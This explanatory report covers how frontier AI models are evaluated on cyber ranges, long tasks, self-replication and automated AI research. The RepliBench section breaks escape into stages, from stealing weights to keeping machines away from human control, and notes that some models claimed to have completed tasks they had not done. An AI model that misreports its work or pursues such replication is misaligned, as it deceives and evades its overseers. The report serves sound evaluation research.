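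With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The contrast is striking, but none of the published accounts gives the number of attempts Sol had, which makes its failure a little harder to weigh.

The newer Astra was also much faster and cheaper. Its median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Both models had perfect scores, so success rates alone would not have shown this difference. If the cost per success fell by about 60%, an attacker with a fixed budget could run roughly two and a half times as many attacks.

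Engadget reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had thought the range would hold "for a lot longer". AISI had tested dozens of models and knew the range better than anyone, yet it underestimated how soon a model would break in. Testers planning their next range should probably assume it will last less time than they expect.

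The Astra models also worked in a way that was new to AISI. Earlier ranges contained weaknesses for a model to find and use, but on Zero Energy the models treated the obstacles as research problems. They formed hypotheses about how the defended services behaved, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. The Jakarta Post quotes AISI as saying that the models are probably more capable than the test showed.

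AISI takes this behaviour as a sign that the Astra models may be better at solving problems independently than earlier models. This is reasonable, but the change of test could partly explain why the behaviour is new. A model working through The Last Ones has little reason to do original research, because the range already includes an easier way forward. Sol's failure on the same range as the Astra models is better evidence that the models themselves improved.

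### The head start

The configuration error was in the range's router, and it let the models reach protected internal systems, including the servers that manage the company's accounts, directly from their starting machine. AISI had meant the models to start outside the protected part of the network, so that they would first have to break into the company's outward-facing machines. Diario TI reports that AISI's review had missed the problem.

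This means the test did not show the models getting into the network from outside. Mathur reports that AISI compares their starting position to "assumed compromise", a kind of test in which testers give the attacker a foothold inside the network and see what happens next. The models still had no login details and had to get from that foothold to control of the research domain. The Last Ones also starts after someone has gained access, so the mistake makes the two ranges' starting points more alike than AISI intended.

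It is less clear how much the mistake helped after the start. Direct access to the internal servers may have given the models more ways to continue, and some of the routes they found might not exist in a corrected version. But real networks contain mistakes like this one, and attackers use them. The result is therefore decent evidence of how the models perform against a well-protected network with one serious error, and weaker evidence of how they would perform against the network AISI thought it had built. If Sol faced the same faulty set-up, which seems likely, the comparison between the models is still fair.

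AISI plans to fix the error and strengthen the isolation between parts of the network. It will then test from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, which should show how much of the difficulty lies in getting in. The results so far cover only OpenAI's models, but AISI expects to test models from other companies too.

The range had other weaknesses that made the models' task easier. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons, the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and no human defenders were watching.

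These details help explain why Irregular and AISI seem to disagree about GPT-6 Astra. Irregular found that the model could not successfully attack "fully hardened" targets, but AISI described Zero Energy as a hardened network, and Astra broke into it every time. They probably meant different things by "hardened". Irregular doesn't define "fully hardened", but running up-to-date software can't be enough to qualify, since Astra exploited the latest release of a database system. FrontierCyber mostly tests whether a model can defeat a particular current product, whereas a network has many systems and connections, and the attacker needs only one combination that works. So Astra can apparently get through a fairly secure network if it is given a foothold, even though the best-protected individual products still resist it.

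## Why is a chain of attack steps harder to judge than a single answer?

A whole attack either succeeds or fails, as a capture-the-flag task does, but the result depends on dozens of steps. The result is therefore very sensitive to small differences in skill, and evaluators can learn little from it about what went wrong.

### Compounding

Suppose a model has the same chance p of succeeding at each of n steps, the steps are independent, and a single failure ends the attack. Its chance of finishing is then

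$$P = p^n$$

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, has 32 steps. Even a model that succeeds at 90% of steps would finish it only about 3% of the time, because 0.9 to the power of 32 is 0.034.

According to the formula, a model needs to succeed at 96.3% of steps to finish 30% of its attempts, and at 98.4% to finish 60%. The two versions of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested had these completion rates. A rise from 96.3% to 98.4% would be easy to miss on a set of separate tasks, but in a long chain it doubles the completion rate. A fairly small gain in reliability can therefore look like a sudden jump in ability.

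Some results from AGENTCYBERRANGE, the open benchmark from Fudan University, look a lot like compounding. Liu and colleagues sorted the flaws in their web applications by depth, the number of interactions needed to reach the vulnerable page. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws at depth 2 and 11% at depth 6, about what you'd expect if it lost a quarter of the remaining flaws with each extra interaction. Deeper flaws may also be harder for other reasons, so the fit could be partly a coincidence.

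The independence assumption is still wrong for most attacks, and the errors can go in either direction.

A model can usually retry a step that failed. If each try has a 50% chance of success and the model gets five tries per step, it passes a given step 31 times out of 32 and finishes a 32-step attack 36% of the time. With one try per step, it would finish about once in four billion attempts. So the completion rate depends heavily on how many retries the token budget and the defenders allow. The Last Ones has no defenders, so the token budget is the main limit on retries.

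Failures can also share a cause. A model that loses track of which accounts it controls may fail at many steps in that run, then do everything right in the next one. Suppose a model passes an average of 31 steps in a 32-step attack. It would finish 97% of its attempts if it failed every step in one run out of 32 and none in the others, but it would never finish if all the failures came from a single step it can't pass.

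Multiplying single-task scores gives poor forecasts of whether a model will finish a chain of steps. GPT-5.5 succeeded about 71% of the time on AISI's expert CTFs. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were independent and it passed each at that rate, it would have roughly a 1 in 50,000 chance of finishing, but it finished two or three times in ten. Many steps in the range are presumably easier than an expert CTF, and the model could retry. The same method is too optimistic for Mythos Preview, which solved all six of the longest single tasks every time in AISI's tests. Even the newer version of Mythos Preview failed The Last Ones in 4 of 10 attempts, with a token budget 40 times larger.

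Single-task scores can also put models in the wrong order. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compares closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on single tasks at all four difficulty levels. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with the older Opus 4.5. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the single-task results because it has few ranges. AISI also says it can't tell from the progress curves whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for one step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

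### Partial credit

AISI reports the average number of steps completed as well as the completion rate, so that unfinished attacks also count. But the average can hide large differences between runs. Mythos Preview's April average of 22 steps on The Last Ones combines three complete runs with seven that averaged about 18, so it doesn't describe either group well.

The table compares Mythos Preview with two other models that had ten attempts each. The last column uses each model's average to calculate how often it would finish if all the steps were equally hard and independent.

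| Model | Average steps | Complete runs | Average steps in failed runs | Predicted completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 16 | 22% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | about 15 | 25% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 3 of 10 | about 18 | 46% |

All three models finished less often than predicted, probably because the later steps are harder, though ten runs each is not much evidence. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. An average that counts every step equally therefore overstates how close a model in the middle of the range is to finishing.

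Kimi K3 and Opus 4.6 have nearly the same average, but Kimi K3 finished once and Opus 4.6 never did. From that one success, NIST concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own when someone directs it and gives it initial access. The success is enough to show that Kimi K3 can do this, but not that it is better at it than Opus 4.6, which might have finished on an eleventh attempt.

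Another option is to record the furthest milestone the model reaches. McFadyen and colleagues describe how the 32 steps form nine milestones on the way to stealing data from a protected internal database. This score is coarser than a step count because each milestone covers three or four steps, but it can be closer to what an attacker gains. A model that stops at step 31 hasn't stolen the data, but it may have obtained passwords or access that a human attacker could use to finish the job. The furthest milestone is therefore more relevant when an attacker works alongside the model, and the completion rate is more relevant when the attacker leaves it running alone.

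Partial credit can also make up a model's entire score. ExploitBench awards credit for each stage of exploiting a flaw in part of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% without getting its own code to run on any of the 41 flaws. NIST reports that the most capable models did so on 20 of them on average.

### Obstacles that hide later skills

In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the office IT of Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range. A newer version later finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version may already have had some of the industrial skill the newer one showed, but it got stuck before reaching the steps that would have tested it.

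A single such obstacle can make a strong model look weak. If a model has a 10% chance of getting past the first step but never fails after that, there is a 35% chance that ten attempts will all end at the first step. Its results would then look the same as those of a model that can't do any of the later steps.

Liu and colleagues describe a similar case on one of their networks. The intended route was to take over a company wiki, find login details there, use them to read private source code, and exploit a new flaw in that code. The agents took over the wiki but didn't search it systematically. PentestGPT-V2, an agent built specifically for security testing, failed at the same step. Because none of the agents reached the code, the test didn't show whether any of them could have found the flaw.

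Testers can get around an obstacle by starting the model beyond it or by giving hints, as Liu and colleagues did. Telling agents which web pages were vulnerable raised success rates by up to 22 percentage points, while also telling them the type of flaw had a smaller, less consistent effect. But a score achieved with hints doesn't measure what the agent can do by itself.

### What ten runs can show

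Whole attacks take a long time to run, so testers usually have few results. The Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that fit the observed share of successes, $\hat p$, in n runs:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. Applied to AISI's ranges, the formula gives:

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
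|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| Mythos Preview in April, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Newer Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap a lot. If both versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 runs, a gap of three or more would appear about 37% of the time. The newer version is probably better, since it also solved Cooling Tower, but the results on The Last Ones alone are weak evidence for that.

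Failing every time is also less conclusive than it looks. If a model has no successes in n runs, the highest success rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If every run fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the model's true success rate is 45% after five runs, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred. To show with the same confidence that the true rate is below 1%, testers would need 299 failures in a row. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token range run costs roughly $85 for Opus 4.6, so 299 runs would cost about $25,000 for one model on one network. A government institute could pay that occasionally, but probably not for every model and every range.

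AISI's *Optimal stopping* also says that evaluations are getting longer and more expensive while quick model releases leave less time for them. It introduces a tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, the tool cut between 57% and 97% of the planned runs. There is much less to cut when a cyber range has only ten runs, and stopping early is riskiest when success is rare, because a single success may be what the test is meant to find. The tool therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

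A few runs can still be enough to show a large difference between models. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol failed all three of its attempts on Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its attempts. If the two models were equally capable, the chance that all three failures among the 14 attempts would be Sol's is 1 in 364.

Results also vary between runs, which an average does not show. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 three times on the web applications. Each run found 16% of the flaws on average, while the three runs together found 28% (31 flaws). The published figures imply that only five flaws turned up in all three runs.

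These intervals don't account for the choice of network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on Zero Energy, which shows that it reliably breaks into that network, and more runs would only make this more certain. On the eight networks that Liu and colleagues built, the best agents took over nearly everything in some and got no further than the entry point in others. Testing a model once on each of ten networks would often be more informative than testing it ten times on the same one, although building a network costs far more than running a model on it.

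### Routes the testers didn't plan

Real attackers can use any route that works, so a grader that looks for particular steps may miss a successful attack. A grader that checks only the final goal can't tell which skills the model used.

The web grader in AGENTCYBERRANGE checks for particular flaws. If an agent claims to have broken into a database, the grader first checks that the agent read a random string stored there. It then compares the web address the agent attacked with the addresses in a list of known flaws. Liu and colleagues added this second check because an application may have several flaws of the same type, and a grader that checks only the outcome can't tell them apart. But a real flaw missing from the list earns nothing in the main score, so GPT-5.5 got no credit there for the zero-day it found in ComfyUI, which was some of the agent's most impressive work. Liu and colleagues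 acknowledge that their graders may undercount partial progress and valid alternative routes.

Zero Energy has the opposite problem, because a model gets full marks for recovering one secret, however it does so. This let the Astra models succeed by attack paths that AISI had not deliberately placed, which a checklist of steps would have missed. But because of the configuration error, they could also skip breaking into the outward-facing machines without losing marks. Someone has to study the runs to find out what the models did, and GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted over 42 hours.

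A compromise is to check the network's state at several points without prescribing how the agent gets there. In the network part of their benchmark, Liu and colleagues check each machine for a marker file that the agent must leave, and use a separate location for files that prove full administrator control. This shows which machines the agent took over and how much control it had, but not how it got in, so two very different attacks can earn the same score.

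For its attack trees, which allow several routes, Irregular also measures how far a model departs from the best decisions. This works only if the designers know those decisions, which becomes less likely as models start finding routes the designers missed.

### Scoring difficulty with SOLVE+

A 30% success rate means little without some idea of how hard the attack was. Irregular's SOLVE scale rates how hard it is to find vulnerabilities and write exploits, and Irregular says leading AI developers have used it for the past 18 months. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* extends the scale to whole attacks and adds four capabilities: reconnaissance, operational security (mainly staying hidden), social engineering (deceiving people), and planning.

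The people who design a scenario score it before any model attempts it. They divide the attack into steps and rate each step on every capability except planning, using written descriptions of what each number means. For the scope of reconnaissance, for example, 0 means the attacker already has the target's exact location, and 10 means the target is actively working against anyone who tries to study it. Internally, Irregular requires peer review of the scores.

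The five capability scores for a step, c₁ to c₅, combine into a step score s:

$$s = \ln\left(\sum_{i=1}^{5} e^{c_i} - 4\right)$$

Suppose a step scores 3.0 for exploit development, 1.9 for operational security and 0 for each of the other three capabilities. The exponentials of these scores are 20.09, 6.69, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 29.77. Subtracting 4 leaves 25.77, and the natural logarithm of that is 3.25, which Irregular gives as 3.2. The result depends mostly on the hardest capability, and the easier one adds only about a quarter of a point. If both scored 3.0, the result would be 3.7.

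The score for a scenario with m steps uses the same kind of sum and adds planning, which gets a single score, o, for the whole attack:

$$S = \frac{o}{5} + \ln\left(\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{s_j} - (m-1)\right)$$

Dividing by five means planning can add at most two points. Irregular calls this its current best estimate. A total below 4 is "easy" and suitable for a newcomer to security research, 4.0 to 6.9 is "medium", 7.0 to 8.9 is "hard", and 9 or more requires top skills.

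Irregular's example is a ten-step exercise based on public reports about APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attacker first sends malware to many people and quickly takes whatever data is within reach. If a victim seems valuable, the attacker switches to quieter methods, steals login details and moves to a second machine. The hardest steps are collecting and removing data, with a difficulty score of 3.0, and moving to the second machine, with a score of 3.4. The whole scenario scores 5.4.

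Every step is in the easy band, but the scenario is medium. Working backwards from the formula gives about 3.9 for the two hardest steps alone. The other eight raise this to about 4.6, and the planning score of 4.2 adds the remaining 0.8. The scenario score captures difficulty that single-task tests miss, since a newcomer who could manage any one of these steps might not manage all ten in a row.

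The formula is closely related to the compounding calculation. Leaving planning aside, it adds up $e^{s}-1$ across the steps. This would match the way chances combine over independent steps if the logarithm of a solver's chance of success at each step fell in proportion to that quantity. Someone with a 90% chance at a step scored 3.0 would then have about a 59% chance of completing all ten steps, or about 30% if the planning points count in the same way. Irregular doesn't derive the formula like this or claim these percentages. But if the scores are used to predict success rates, they have the same weaknesses as the simple calculation, because the formula doesn't account for retries, shared causes of failure or a single step that a particular model can't pass.

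The total also depends on how the designers divide up an attack. If they split a step scored 3.0 into two and give each half 3.0, the total rises to 3.7. To keep it at 3.0, they would have to give each half about 2.4. Irregular acknowledges that the scale is subjective, and it reports each step's score alongside the total because very different attacks can have the same total.

A more basic problem is that SOLVE+ measures difficulty for people. Irregular chose this because difficulty for a model is a less established concept, but what is hard for people and what is hard for a model can differ a lot. AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily completes others that people find hard. Irregular's difficulty predictions also fitted the FrontierCyber results poorly, and GPT-6 Astra was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at evading detection. For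 such a model, operational security could easily be the hardest part of the step in the worked example, though it adds only a quarter of a point.

Irregular also suggests reading a SOLVE+ score as a measure of uplift, arguing that a model that completes an expert-level step gives its operator expert-level ability. This is true only if the operator can get the model to that step and use its output.

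## How is autonomy tested?

Cyber ranges test one form of autonomy, because taking over a network can require hours of unassisted work. Outside hacking, evaluators test three other abilities: whether a model can finish long tasks alone, copy and sustain itself on new computers, and do AI research. Each ability has its own tests, and a model can do well on one ability and badly on another.

### Long independent work

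The best-known tests of long tasks come from METR, a non-profit whose name stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, describe METR's original suite of 170 tasks, which has three parts. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. RE-Bench supplied seven research-engineering problems, each of which takes an expert about eight hours. METR also wrote 66 very short tasks, because early models such as GPT-2 failed everything that takes a person more than a minute. Some examples show the range:

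| Time for a skilled person | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix an error in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trading strategies about 30 times faster without changing what it does |

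An HCAST task consists of written instructions, some starting files and a program that scores the result. The agent works through a command line. METR keeps most of the tasks private so that models don't train on them. *Think Fast* (2026) counts 189 tasks in 78 families in the full HCAST collection. It lists a web-hacking capture-the-flag challenge among the few tasks that METR has published. A rise in a model's METR score can therefore come partly from better hacking.

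To find out how long the HCAST tasks take people, METR had professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience attempt them in the same environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating and paid bonuses for success and speed. The professionals succeeded in 286 of about 460 attempts. The official time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours. METR had no successful timed attempt for 21 of the 97 tasks and estimated those times instead.

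Leaving out the failed attempts probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, since the people who would have needed longest are the most likely to give up. But METR's times also overstate how long tasks would take people who know the project, because they are for someone who has the right skills but has never seen it. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintain it. If that ratio held elsewhere, a task METR counts as eight hours would take an insider about 30 to 90 minutes.

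A program grades the agent's work, and on most tasks the result is either success or failure. Some tasks produce a continuous score, for example when the agent has to reduce a model's error. For these, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. The pass mark for RE-Bench is the average score of experts who worked for seven to nine hours. Models in 2025 usually scored below it, so their partial progress mostly didn't count in the results. METR ran each agent about eight times per task and calculated the agent's time horizon from the successes and failures.

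Failed runs give some idea of what changed as models improved. Kwa and colleagues classified 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did this in only two. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early. A good part of the progress on long tasks therefore came from noticing mistakes and trying something else, which would also help a model carry out an attack chain.

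The tasks in HCAST and RE-Bench are tidier than most real work. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make a job messy, such as a limited resource or the need to coordinate with others in real time, and gave each task a point for each one it had. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. They estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted. If that trend continued, the success rate would be about 70 points lower for a research paper than for an average task. No task was messy enough to check this, so the figure is only suggestive, but a model that can do an eight-hour METR task may well fail at eight hours of ordinary research. However, models improved about as quickly on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones.

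In January 2026, METR expanded the suite to 228 tasks, removing 15 old tasks and revising 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31, so the human times are least certain for the tasks that matter most for the strongest models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already described the larger suite as nearly saturated. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's later finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. This figure is a minimum because the suite has too few harder tasks.

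AISI has a separate set of software tasks, and experts estimated how long each would take a person. AISI reports that in late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of the tasks estimated to take at least an hour, and that by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. The finding of rapid growth is more credible because two organisations reached it with different tasks, but both used well-defined software problems and could have missed the same weaknesses.

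### Copying itself

Nobody can responsibly test self-replication by releasing a model onto the internet, so the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (April 2025) breaks the ability into parts and tests each one separately. It adapts fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to trace how a system could fail. The researchers started with a model that spreads copies of itself across the internet and worked backwards to four things it would have to do: get hold of its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), obtain money or computing power, install working copies on new machines, and keep those machines running without people regaining control.

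The researchers split each of these abilities further into parts they could test, which gave them 20 evaluations. (AISI's announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another.) In one evaluation, the agent has to open an account with a cloud-computing provider. In another, it has to move model weights off a server with security measures of varying strength. The evaluation closest to actual replication requires an agent to install a copy of itself on another machine in a closed network, and the copy then has to do the same. AISI ran everything in a sandbox and simulated outside services where it could.

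AISI tested seven frontier models. The best one scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. These scores are less alarming than they sound, because each is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts would score 52%.

The models did best with well-defined interfaces. They could navigate cloud providers' websites, rent machines of the right size and make cryptocurrency payments. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. But they all struggled with the kind of identity check banks use, which would have made ordinary financial services hard to reach without a human accomplice. They also had trouble with realistic protections on model weights and with setting up copies that would keep running.

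Some failures may not have been due to a lack of ability. Models claimed to have finished tasks when they had done nothing, ignored parts that seemed unethical, or noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue. AISI also expected scores on the identity check to rise soon, because image generation had improved since the tests.

For its later trends report, AISI compared models over time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. These rates aren't comparable with the "one success in ten" scores from April. They are also averages across different skills. Models were good at obtaining money and computing power, but noticeably worse at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them.

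AISI thought these models, from summer 2025, were unlikely to replicate in real conditions, because the tests simplify the real actions and a model on the internet would have to complete several of them in a row without anyone noticing. The Astra models that took over AISI's Zero Energy network in 2026 had to get into one protected system after another, which is at least related to the later stages of replication. The 60% figure is therefore probably too low for the strongest models of late 2026, though a cyber score can't show by how much.

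### Automating AI research

Much of AI research consists of deciding which questions are worth pursuing, and no program can check whether a decision like that was right. Developers have mostly tested the parts of AI research that have a measurable result.

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and tells it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Every model gets the same goal, starting code and checks, so these results are good evidence that models have become much better at this kind of optimisation.

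Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and that it isn't a real-world training speed-up. There is a second reason to be careful, which Anthropic discusses in connection with its own organisation. Speeding up one part of a process leaves the other parts as slow as before. If a step takes up a fraction f of a project's time and becomes s times faster, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of the whole project:

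$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Suppose optimising code takes half of a project's time. Making that half 3 times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of 1.5, and making it 52 times faster raises the factor to 1.96. The factor can't exceed 2, however fast that half becomes. Going from 3 to 52 would therefore speed up the project by less than a third.

In another Anthropic experiment, teams of Claude agents worked more independently on a known problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the performance gap they closed between the weaker model and the stronger model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and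 written the scoring rules. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

Anthropic has also tried to test research judgement. It collected 129 moments in real work sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion in 51% of cases for the best model in November 2025, and in 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. With 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 points.

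These moments were selected because the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If real research contained equal numbers of both kinds, the judge would prefer the models' suggestions roughly 40% of the time. The results suggest that the models' judgement is improving, but they don't show that it is better than that of Anthropic's researchers.

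#### Measuring a company's own work

A company can also measure how much of its research AI already does. In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing a prototype measure called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Based on internal records, including Slack messages, Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

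This index covers real work, which fixed tasks don't. But Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks without making research much faster if people still do everything that takes a long time. The 26% also depends on where Anthropic draws the line between close direction and supervision, because most of the remaining work is just below that line. Anthropic made the assessment itself. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that the company believes other developers could produce the same measure and third parties could validate it. That would make the index much more useful.

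Even AI companies find it hard to measure how much AI speeds up their work. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research employees how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which Anthropic suspects is too high. METR had sought firmer evidence from randomised trials that compared how long developers took on tasks with and without AI. The early-2025 models slowed experienced developers down. Newer data suggested a speed-up, but METR now calls the method unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld particular tasks, because they expected AI to make that work faster. Many also run several agents at once, so the time spent on one task is no longer a good measure of how fast they work.

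OpenAI's claim about its own research is harder to assess. It said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that the 81-page system card doesn't mention GPT-5.6 Sol's contribution. Estimating the weeks saved also requires guessing how long the work would have taken without the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, complains in *When AI Builds AI* that public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures like OpenAI's.

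#### Two papers that their graders rejected

Kirgis and colleagues, most of them from outside the AI companies, tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differs too much from the data a model was trained on. For each question, the agent got six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and internet access. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

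Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question. The usual alternative is to submit AI-written papers to a conference without saying who wrote them. But when NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that were accepted.

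The graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including literature searches, hundreds of experiments and repairs to broken computing set-ups. Humans helped only with practical matters, such as fixing a bug in the scaffold, giving the agents an extra day and asking for a more readable draft. The engineering went better than expected, since 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had predicted that the agents would hit errors they couldn't resolve.

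Their research judgement was much worse. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small tests that couldn't support that decision, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A separate AI reviewer rejected every draft, often for the same reasons the human graders later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats to their papers when they should have changed the experiments.

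Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have favoured their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding software and saw nearly all the same problems, so the result doesn't depend on one company's model. Neither experiment included GPT-6 Astra, which came out later.

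Claude agents closed 97% of the gap on one open research problem, while another Claude agent got 1 out of 6 on a different one. This is probably because of the scoring rules: the agents in Anthropic's experiment could see whether a number was going up, while those in the shadow evaluations had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. People disagree about how much this matters for AI progress. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude already excels at this. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. If Anthropic is right, agents that fail at original papers could still speed up AI development a lot.

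### From components to the whole threat

Most of these tests measure parts of an ability, and passing every part doesn't prove that a model can do the whole thing. Suppose replication has four stages and a model passes them with probabilities p₁ to p₄. Even if each stage is exactly as hard in reality as in the test, the chance P of passing all four in one attempt could be anywhere in this range:

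$$\max(0,\; p_1+p_2+p_3+p_4-3) \;\le\; P \;\le\; \min(p_1,p_2,p_3,p_4)$$

A model that passes each stage 60% of the time could complete the whole sequence in anywhere from 0% to 60% of attempts, depending on how often its successes occur in the same attempt. If the stages were independent, it would complete the sequence 13% of the time. At 90% per stage, the range is 60% to 90%. These figures would be lower in real conditions, where the stages are harder and the model has to go unnoticed throughout.

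Tests of components are still useful because they put an upper limit on how often a model can replicate. A model can't complete the whole sequence more often than it passes the necessary stage it passes least often, so if it can never pass one of them, it can't replicate. Simplified tests help with this argument, since a model that fails the easy version will probably fail the real one. For RepliBench, the AI Security Institute claims only that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate by itself.

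The argument works only if the model really lacks the ability. A model that refuses a task because it has noticed the simulation might still be able to do it elsewhere. The missing stage must also be necessary. A model that can't pass a bank's identity check may not need a bank account if it can break into other people's computers. An open-weight model doesn't have to steal its weights, because anyone can download them. A human accomplice could fill other gaps.

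A missing component is much less reassuring for AI research. A model trying to escape its developer's control would usually have to manage without the developer's help, but a company that wants faster research will supply whatever judgement its models lack. Anthropic says its staff already do this. It also says human review of code has become a bottleneck as Claude writes more of it. People could therefore lose track of how their AI systems work long before any model can do research entirely by itself.

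Outsiders can at least check a company's reasoning about this risk. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It published two versions of its review, one of the text it originally received and one that anticipated Anthropic's changes, and recommends reading the first version.

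## How is the length of a task turned into a score?

METR scores a model by its time horizon, the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. METR predicts that a model with a 50% time horizon of five hours will succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person five hours. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can keep working. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can do.

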